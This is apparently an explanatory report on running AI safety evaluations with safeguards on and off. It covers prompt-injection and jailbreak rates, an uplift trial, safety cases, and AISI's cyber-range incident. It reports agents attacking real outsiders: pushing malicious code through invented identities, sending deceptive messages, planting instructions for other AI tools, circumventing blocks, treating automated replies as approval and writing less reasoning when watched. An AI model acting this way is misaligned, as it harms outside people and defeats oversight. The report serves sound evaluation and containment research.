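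| Claude Opus 5.5, coding and computer use | Trained model | Additional production safeguards off |
| Claude Opus 5.5, influence campaign | Helpful-only variant | Safety training reduced |

Even with these safeguards off, the trained models kept the refusals they had learned. A jailbreak result for Astra therefore measures how well those refusals work without other safeguards, not what Astra could do if it never refused. Only the influence-campaign test in the table comes close to measuring that.

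A comparison between two models is also hard to interpret unless both had the same protection. In the Gray Swan test, an outside company hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, a technique called prompt injection. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards were on but, in its description of the test, doesn't say whether Sol's were. If Sol ran without them, some of the improvement came from the safeguards rather than the model.

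OpenAI tested how agents behave after they are blocked. In one test, each run began just after Auto-review, a second model that checks commands, had rejected a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, and Astra never did. In another test, the agent had just met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that many of its production controls would plausibly have stopped these attempts, so a test with the controls on could have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

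The 64% and 19% apply only to runs that hit a barrier. If an agent hits a barrier in 5% of its tasks and gets around it 19% of the time, it gets around a barrier in about 1% of all tasks.

### The same test with and without a safeguard

A few published tests give rates both with and without safeguards. The first row of the next table comes from VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and measures prompt injection against an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The other rows come from OpenAI's office tasks, in which agents used email, browsers and sales software, and measure harmful outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. The safeguard in the OpenAI tests is a written policy on when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval.

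| Test | Safeguard off | Safeguard on | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at least one successful injection in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, harmful outcomes in office tasks | 19.7% | 7.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, same tasks | 13.5% | 5.7% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same tasks | 18.8% | 8.0% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tasks | 3.4% | 3.0% | 88% |

The confirmation policy removed more than half of the harmful outcomes for each of the GPT-5.6 models but only about an eighth of Astra's. Astra may already have been asking for approval in the cases the policy covers, leaving mostly failures that the policy doesn't address. Its rate of private-data leaks, which OpenAI reports separately from the overall rate, was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of runs, so even Astra's overall drop from 3.4% to 3.0% could be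 due to chance.

Sol's rate of harmful outcomes was 2.7 times Astra's with the policy on, which is the default, and 5.5 times Astra's with it off. A company choosing between the two models from the default results alone would underestimate how much worse Sol would do than Astra if someone left the policy out of the agent's instructions.

In the prompt-injection test, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in about 95% of scenarios within 15 attempts and in practically all of them within 200. The lower actual rate suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would overstate the danger from a persistent attacker in this test.

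The number of scenarios may also have been small. The two percentages match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, though larger samples could produce them too. If there were only 14 scenarios, the safeguards changed the final outcome in about three, which is weak evidence of how well they work. Neither figure is a general rate for Opus 4.6, since the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards.

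### Novices with chatbots in a laboratory

A model can do well on biology questions without being much help to someone doing lab work. Human uplift trials measure that help directly by comparing the results of people who have access to a model with those of people who don't. These trials can be run with the model's safeguards on or off. If the filters are on and access makes no difference, the model may have been unable to help, or the filters may have blocked useful answers.

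*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, without being taught the methods, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

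The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without access (6.6%) completed all three.

The paper states that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", so the lack of a significant difference can't be due to classifiers blocking useful answers. This makes the result more informative about misuse than the same result would be with classifiers on. However, the models listed are standard releases such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, not helpful-only models, and they presumably kept the refusals they had learned in training. The harmless stand-in tasks probably triggered few refusals, but an actual weapons project might trigger many more.

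The result also falls well short of showing that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

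Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with the models succeeded at growing cells more often (69% compared with 55%), and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers chose to run an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

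Some of the shortfall came from how people used the models, as two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences. More skilled users, or the stronger models released since, could do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

To measure what the classifiers themselves contribute, a trial would need a third group using models with them turned on. That would be expensive, because each group would need about 320 people for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate. The existing trial already took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

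Companies also run smaller exercises with experts, which are quicker but depend more on opinion. In the card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These are guesses about what would have happened, and the laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust them. During the trial, people without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped, while people who had them became less convinced that they did.

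### Turning safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

A developer with all these results still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write one for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. Their argument is based on measuring how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, then estimating how many would-be attackers that effort would deter.

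With invented figures, the calculation could go like this:

1. Each year, 1,000 people consider using the assistant for a certain kind of attack. Without it, 0.1% of them would succeed. With an unprotected assistant, 0.3% would. The unprotected assistant therefore adds two successful attacks a year.
2. The developer hires a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and finds that getting all the necessary help takes about 50 hours of work.
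3. The developer estimates that 5% of attackers would put in those 50 hours. The rest would give up on the assistant and be no more successful than before.
4. Only 50 people now gain the extra 0.2 percentage points, so the protected assistant adds 0.1 attacks a year.

This approach uses evidence from tests run before and after safeguards are added. The first step requires measuring what the model can do without safeguards, and the second requires measuring how well the safeguards resist attack. A refusal rate alone provides neither measurement, since a persistent attacker can keep rewording a refused request.

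The estimate can also change after release. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the effort to one hour, and 80% of attackers are willing to spend that. While the jailbreak works, the assistant adds attacks at a rate of 1.6 a year. The total for the year rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 if the developer fixes it in two weeks, or to 0.85 if the fix takes six months. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues include this kind of updating in their case so that the developer tracks the risk and can respond quickly to new threats.

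The weakest input is probably the share of attackers who would persist. A red team can show that the work takes 50 hours, but its members are usually paid, so their persistence is weak evidence of how long someone planning an attack would keep trying. If the true share were 20% instead of 5%, the remaining risk would be four times as high. A few attackers could also be skilled enough to do the work in five hours, even if the average is 50.

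How much the model helps attackers is also uncertain, as the laboratory trial showed. If it helped half as much, the estimates with and without safeguards would both halve. The conclusion that safeguards remove 95% of the added risk would still hold, but a decision based on the absolute number of attacks might change.

### Objections to testing and publishing both

Training a model to stop refusing could damage its other skills, and tests of the resulting helpful-only model would then understate what an attacker could get from the released one. To check this, Bowen and colleagues made approximate helpful-only versions of Llama 3 models. Refusals fell sharply, and scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions held up. This suggests that the models kept their factual knowledge, but they could still have lost skill at long practical tasks. A developer can test for that loss by giving both versions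 the same harmless tasks, such as a long programming job or a permitted biology protocol. If the helpful-only version does noticeably worse, its results on dangerous tasks are probably too low as well.

Ordinary users meet the protected model, so protected results are largely the ones that matter to them. But "the protected model" increasingly covers several products, and a single protected result can't describe them all. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Mythos, which Anthropic offers to approved organizations, has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security explains that when Fable's classifiers block a biology request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 5, so a biology score for Fable could partly be a score for Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 itself handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt gives it safety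 instructions, than through the API without that prompt. Results for the underlying model at least give outsiders a common starting point, and Help Net Security reports that outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

A more limited version of the objection is that if a helpful-only model can't do anything dangerous, a developer can argue for its safety without testing refusals. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. That is only partly convincing, because safeguards don't transfer reliably between models. OpenAI's confirmation policy did much less for Astra than for the GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI had to adjust the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol after finding that they had become easier to jailbreak, according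 to thezvi. Refusal tests on the current model can expose a safeguard that plainly doesn't work, but the developer will have to repeat them on the next model.

Attackers could use a published table of results for models without safeguards to see which model is most worth jailbreaking or stealing. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least state publicly whether a model has crossed a set threshold, and give the details in confidence to a government institute that publishes a summary. Companies already do some of this in their cards. Anthropic says it treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. Its February card was more detailed about prompt injection, giving success rates by type of system, number of attempts and safeguard setting. The different treatment makes sense because businesses that deploy agents need the injection rates to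 protect themselves, whereas few people outside government could use detailed weapons results defensively.

The helpful-only model is a more serious security risk than the table of results, because anyone who stole it would have a version with the refusals already removed. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can restrict access to it and protect it well. A developer whose security isn't good enough to do that would have trouble justifying making such a model, particularly if its ordinary model is already known to be dangerous.

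## Cyber tests with the classifiers switched off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new AI models can break into computer networks. Developers protect many of their models with cyber classifiers, filters that block activity resembling an attack. AISI asks developers to turn these filters off for its tests. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests targeted real people and organizations.

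### Why AISI wants the classifiers off

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks that resemble real ones. An agent gets a goal, such as finding protected data, and pursues it over many steps without help. Most of those steps are hacking, so an active classifier could end the run early. AISI would then record a failed attack, much as a chemistry test can record a refusal as a wrong answer. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it turns classifiers off to measure the most a model can do, under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

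Real attackers won't always face a classifier either, because some will find a way around it and others will use models whose weights are public. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who expects open models to match the cyber skills of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027. He bases this on AISI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Testing Astra without its classifiers therefore also gives an early indication of the cyber skills that open models may soon have.

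### 122 runs with the internet open

In the July test, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs. The classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour, but the agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July.

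AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions meant for other AI tools. One agent left notes and accounts online that later agents in the test found and used.

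The maintainer, who was outside the test and had never agreed to take part in it, refused the code. That refusal was the safeguard that worked in the worst case. AISI says some actions had a limited effect, but its investigation found no real-world harm. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another testing organization disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI.

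### AISI's explanation

The agents had a hard task and kept looking for ways to finish it. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI doesn't think the error fully explains the behavior, because agents acted the same way in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI also had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, so the alert came from general security monitoring.

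AISI warns that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people, according to a passage of its technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

### How much the missing classifiers explain

The incident shows that at least two models, without a blocking classifier, will sometimes attack outsiders to finish a task when nobody has asked them to. It can't show how many of the 19 actions a classifier would have stopped. The classifiers were off and the internet was open in all 122 runs, so neither condition can explain why 10 runs went wrong and 112 didn't. The errors in the task prompt varied between runs, but AISI didn't assign them at random, and they occurred alongside the other conditions.

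It isn't clear what the test removed from Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers this model by invitation only, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers in its publicly available sibling, Fable 5. AISI says the tested configurations aren't commercially available, but invited customers may have been using something close to the model that took 17 of the 19 actions. If so, only Sol's single bad run clearly involved a model without its usual cyber classifiers.

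The rates are also less precise than they would be if the runs were independent. Independent runs would give Mythos 5 a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. But AISI says most of the activity came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used what an earlier one had left online. An agent that finds an invitation to cooperate faces a different test from one that doesn't. In the extreme case, one agent's choice led to most of the nine bad runs, and they are closer to a single event than to nine separate ones.

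### A comparison that would isolate the classifiers

To measure the effect of the classifiers, testers would have to run the same tasks with and without them. They would also need a simulated internet, with simulated maintainers to answer messages, and would have to reset it after every run so that agents couldn't leave anything for each other.

Simply switching the classifier on in half the runs could give a misleading answer, because the assigned task is itself hacking. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents attack outsiders when the classifier is off. With it on, the classifier stops 90 of 100 agents during the assigned task, and 2 of the remaining 10 attack outsiders. The rate falls from 20% to 2%, mainly because the classifier stopped most agents before they had a chance to attack outsiders. The remaining agents are just as inclined to attack as before.

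Three randomly assigned settings would separate these effects:

1. The classifier records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. This gives the unprotected rate, and shows whether the classifier would have caught each agent's first out-of-scope action or stopped the run earlier.
2. The classifier blocks everything it flags, as it would for ordinary customers.
3. The classifier blocks only flagged actions aimed at targets outside the agreed scope. The agent can continue its assigned task, so testers can see whether it gives up on outsiders after a block or tries another route.

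Mythos 5 would need to borrow Fable 5's classifiers for this. With each setting, testers should count attempted attacks as well as completed ones.

If 20% of runs go out of scope without blocking, testers need about 75 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 5%. For a model with a rate like Sol's, detecting a drop from 3% to 1% would take about 770 runs per setting.

The testers should also vary whether the task has an intended solution and whether the instructions forbid internet use. Together with the three classifier settings, that makes 12 combinations. With 225 runs, each combination gets about 19, which is enough to compare the classifier settings overall but too few to learn, for example, whether a classifier matters more when the task is impossible.

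### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version of the incident

AISI's next published test removed the danger to outsiders but still did not include a comparison with the classifiers on. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave it simulated cyber challenges modeled on recent incidents. The challenges were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the result of every action, so the agent could not reach a real system.

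Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

These rates include only completed attacks, so a weaker model might have tried as often as Astra and failed more often. But AISI also says Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the two older models, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

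Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. The 29.2% therefore reflects the lack of a working human safeguard as well as the lack of classifiers.

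### Two different rates for Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes what appears to be the same evaluation but gives a much lower rate.

| Published | Instructions | Model | Runs with an out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, by OpenAI | Internet not mentioned | Astra | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| 3 September, by OpenAI | Internet more explicitly off limits | Astra | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
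| 28 September, by AISI | Original wording | Astra | 29.2% |
| 28 September, by AISI | Original wording | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |

Neither account explains the gap. A stricter definition of an attack can't explain AISI's higher rate for Astra, because counting only completed attacks would lower it. AISI's figures probably come from different runs. Its 6.3% for Sol can't come from 499 or 500 runs, because 31 attacks would round to 6.2% and 32 to 6.4%. Both of AISI's figures do fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, though other totals fit too. Even with only 48 runs, a difference as large as 29.2% against 12.0% is unlikely to be due to chance.

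AISI may have changed the scenarios during September or reported on those most likely to provoke an attack. OpenAI mentions such a subset when describing Astra's reasoning. If all 60 attacks had occurred in a subset of about 205 of the 499 runs, the rate in that subset would have been 29%. These explanations are guesses. AISI's figures compare the models with each other, while OpenAI's compare two sets of instructions for Astra, so it would be a mistake to combine them and claim that clearer instructions cut attacks from 29.2% to 0.4%.

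On OpenAI's figures alone, putting the internet off limits more explicitly cut the attack rate by about 97% while the classifiers stayed off. The July agents had no such instruction, so its absence could explain as much of that incident as the missing classifiers do. Instructions still aren't a reliable barrier. Two attacks in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.4%, and at that rate an organization that runs thousands of agents should expect some attacks.

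### Whether the agent takes the simulation for real

In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The test overstates the danger if Astra attacks outsiders only when it has worked out that they aren't real, and understates it if Astra behaves better when it suspects a test. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results.

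An agent's statement that its targets are fake isn't much comfort, because the agent can be wrong, and its mistaken belief doesn't protect the person whose computer it attacks. According to OpenAI, models from other companies in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

OpenAI measured realism directly in a separate simulation based on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. A judge model had to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record. It picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models.

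OpenAI then checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behavior. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all the tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. So the difference didn't depend on awareness that the models put in writing. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and ordinary coding tasks are probably easier to simulate than the internet.

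AISI could learn more by running the same challenge at several levels of realism. If the attack rate stays the same as AISI removes the simulation's mistakes, awareness of the simulation is probably not causing the attacks. If the rate falls, those mistakes partly explain the 29.2% figure.

### Which controls may come off

A simulation is one way to keep a dangerous test away from the public. More generally, testers need outer containment, a boundary that stays in place no matter which safeguards they switch off inside it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes an inner sandbox that contains the agents and their test resources. Testers may relax safeguards there to see the behavior those safeguards normally suppress. The network limits, the monitor, the records and the means of stopping the test sit outside the sandbox, where no agent can change them.

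Applied to AISI's July test, this would mean:

| Control | In July | With outer containment |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off | May stay off |
| Internet access | Open | Blocked, or limited to what the task needs |
| Instructions about scope | Nothing about outsiders | May vary, because the boundary doesn't depend on them |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring | Dedicated monitoring throughout each run |
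| Shutdown | All runs ended within about an hour of the alert | Also covers anything the agents started or left behind |

The internet row matters most. AISI's agents needed to download tools but not to open accounts or write to strangers, so a read-only copy of the tools would have been enough. A network control can block the public internet regardless of how the agent plans to solve its task, so it doesn't need to be as capable as the agent. Lu notes that this advantage doesn't extend to every kind of safety check.

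AISI stresses that its agents didn't break out of their sandbox, because it had given them internet access. In contrast, OpenAI reports that in its own July incident, models running under reduced safeguards exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organizations' systems. A second boundary is meant to contain an agent that defeats the inner one in this way.

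For actions that a simple rule can't judge, Lu recommends having several supervisors, human or AI, assess each action separately before comparing their findings. This makes the test slower and more expensive, and supervisors who rely on the same wrong information can all miss the same danger. Lu proposes these designs but doesn't report any trial of them.

### Watching a test without disturbing it

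If a monitor blocks an agent, evaluators can't see what the agent would have done, and the agent learns that it is being watched. Lu instead proposes silent monitoring, in which the monitor copies the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and reports only to the evaluators. It never questions the agent, changes its inputs or rewards, or writes anything where the agent could read it. If an agent breaks out of the inner sandbox, evaluators can let it continue inside the outer boundary and see what it does next. Under Lu's rules, they must stop the run if it could affect real people or systems, exceeds the agreed limits or becomes too hard to monitor.

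An experiment by OpenAI supports keeping the monitor secret. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server while a monitor read only Astra's written reasoning. When Astra didn't know it was being monitored, the monitor caught every successful attack. When a message mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less, though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

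It is therefore safer to record actions, particularly for outside testers, who may not get the full reasoning. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber runs. One drawback of a silent monitor is that it never corrects the agent, so the boundary has to hold until the evaluators act.

### Stopping everything the agent started

An agent's work can continue after its run is ended, because it may have launched a program, scheduled a task or handed a job to another agent. Lu's coordinated shutdown relies on a record of these actions that the agents can't alter. The controller uses this record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. A separate verifier then checks that nothing is still running.

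An agent could set up a program that starts if the agent stops sending it a regular signal. The evaluators would have to disable that program before stopping the agent, or the shutdown would trigger it.

Shutting down a test also can't undo what the agents have already done outside it. After AISI ended its runs in July, the agents' accounts and messages were still on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove them and notify the users the agents had contacted.

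### AISI's changes and the official guidance

When it discovered the incident, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then announced three main changes to its testing:

- Testers must justify internet access for each evaluation, and cyber ranges will get detailed network controls, which AISI says it already used in its other evaluations.
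- Dedicated monitoring will watch each evaluation as it runs and be able to flag or block out-of-scope actions.
- Extra checks will confirm that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

AISI also began searching old transcripts for similar behavior. iTnews reported that the material contains close to four million messages. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its recent security changes and the work that remained.

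Government guidance now covers this kind of testing. Lu points to joint guidance from the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, and to guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate on securing AI testing environments. AISI's guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the evaluation, and AISI adds that good containment should hold even if the model tests the sandbox's limits.

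Developers have a part in this because they decide what outside testers can access. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to its testing partners for riskier evaluations. A paper by the British think tank RUSI (2026), which drew on 39 experts, describes the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce them.

AISI's December 2026 test shows some of the new practice. The models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted way in. Their safeguards were off again, but this time they had no internet access, according to an AISI passage quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI still measured a large difference between the models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

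However, AISI made another configuration mistake. An error in the range's router let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models could have broken in from outside. With the network closed in December, this error affected only the measurement, whereas a faulty task prompt in July had helped push agents toward real people.

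## What safety rules require of the test configuration

AISI gets models without their classifiers because it asks for them and developers agree. Some laws, voluntary codes and company policies tell developers how to test, but few say explicitly whether safeguards should be on or off. Most have separate provisions for measuring what a model can do and for checking its safeguards, and developers have to work out the test conditions from both.

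As an example of how these rules would apply, suppose a helpful-only version of a chatbot would give dangerous answers to 60% of test requests about chemical weapons. The chatbot itself gives them to 10% with its learned refusals intact but its filter off, and to 0.2% with the filter on.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how to meet those duties. The chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

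Companies must meet the duties behind the code whether or not they sign it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026. A signatory that skips a test in the code hasn't automatically broken the law, but it must show in another way that it assessed the risk properly. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

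The code's rules on elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) come closest to specifying how developers should set up their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes them. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods that keep a test from underestimating the model, and their elicitation must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way developers expect people to use the model. Suggested methods include fine-tuning.

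Those two requirements suggest different configurations. A skilled misuser might train away the chatbot's refusals, so matching that person's abilities means testing something like the helpful-only version. To match ordinary use, developers would leave the filter on. The elicitation rules don't specify which safeguards to switch off for either test. The code also requires developers to assess how well their safeguards work, including under attack, so they still have to test with safeguards on.

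Once a model is on the market, the code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. A developer that has never built a helpful-only model could offer its least protected version.

Signatories must also have independent evaluators take part in their model evaluations. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, lists two exemptions, one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator and the other for models "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the test for similarity. If both models had filters on during the benchmarks, their scores could match even if one was far more dangerous without its filter.

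Developers send their detailed results to the EU's AI Office. They only have to publish a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public might not see either the 10% or the 0.2% figure.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts models by how much they could contribute to severe harm. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this level requires stronger safeguards.

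OpenAI prepares a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. For the capability tests, OpenAI's framework calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, even if the company has to train one specially. None of the other current texts is as explicit about how a developer should run its own tests.

This instruction prevents a circular argument. If OpenAI ran the capability test on the filtered chatbot, the 0.2% result might place the model below High. The framework would then no longer require the filter that produced the low result, and OpenAI could remove it.

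The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about evaluations or about how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The first criticism overlooks the instruction about refusals, but the second is fair. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the framework doesn't set a sufficiently low failure rate.

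The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI planned to publish both reports with each new model. The framework itself requires only that OpenAI publish capability results for major releases and information about safeguards for models at High or above, and OpenAI may summarize or redact either. Outside testing is largely at OpenAI's discretion, and the framework doesn't entitle anyone to the version that rarely refuses.

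These rules may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process that evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage of development and requires a safety review before the next. This commits OpenAI more fully to testing both, but the post doesn't specify which safeguards should be off in which test.

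### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied until February 2026, told evaluators to account for possible jailbreaks and stolen weights by testing models without refusal training or other safety mechanisms that could hide dangerous abilities. The current version, 3.4 (2026), has no such instruction. It instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the evidence about each model's capabilities, the safeguards in place, their effectiveness, and the remaining risk.

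Anthropic may not have changed its practice, since it tested a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But it could now stop such tests without breaking any explicit rule in its policy.

The policy does give Anthropic an indirect reason to continue. For models that could help people make known chemical weapons, it recommends that developers present a strong case that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights would significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm. A thief could remove both the filter and the refusals, so the 0.2% result is useless for the theft part of the case, and even the 10% may be too low.

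Anthropic also tests its safeguards directly. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of matching or beating the combined findings of the people it pays to report jailbreaks. This tests the protected system, but it was a roadmap goal, not a permanent requirement of the policy.

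Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates the two kinds of argument in its chapter on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It argues separately that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, so a reader who doubts the safeguards can still assess the first claim.

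Anthropic can redact sensitive parts of the public report. It must get an outside review if the redactions are significant and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to give them access to any version of the model.

It isn't entirely clear whether this requirement now applies, because the review rule refers to models and Anthropic has announced that it met the threshold without identifying a released model that did. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic made the announcement in November, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't think that model has met the threshold.

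Outsiders can still get access by agreement. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. In 2024, Anthropic also outlined what it called a non-binding plan to adjust safeguards for vetted partners, for purposes such as safety testing.

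### NIST guidance and California law

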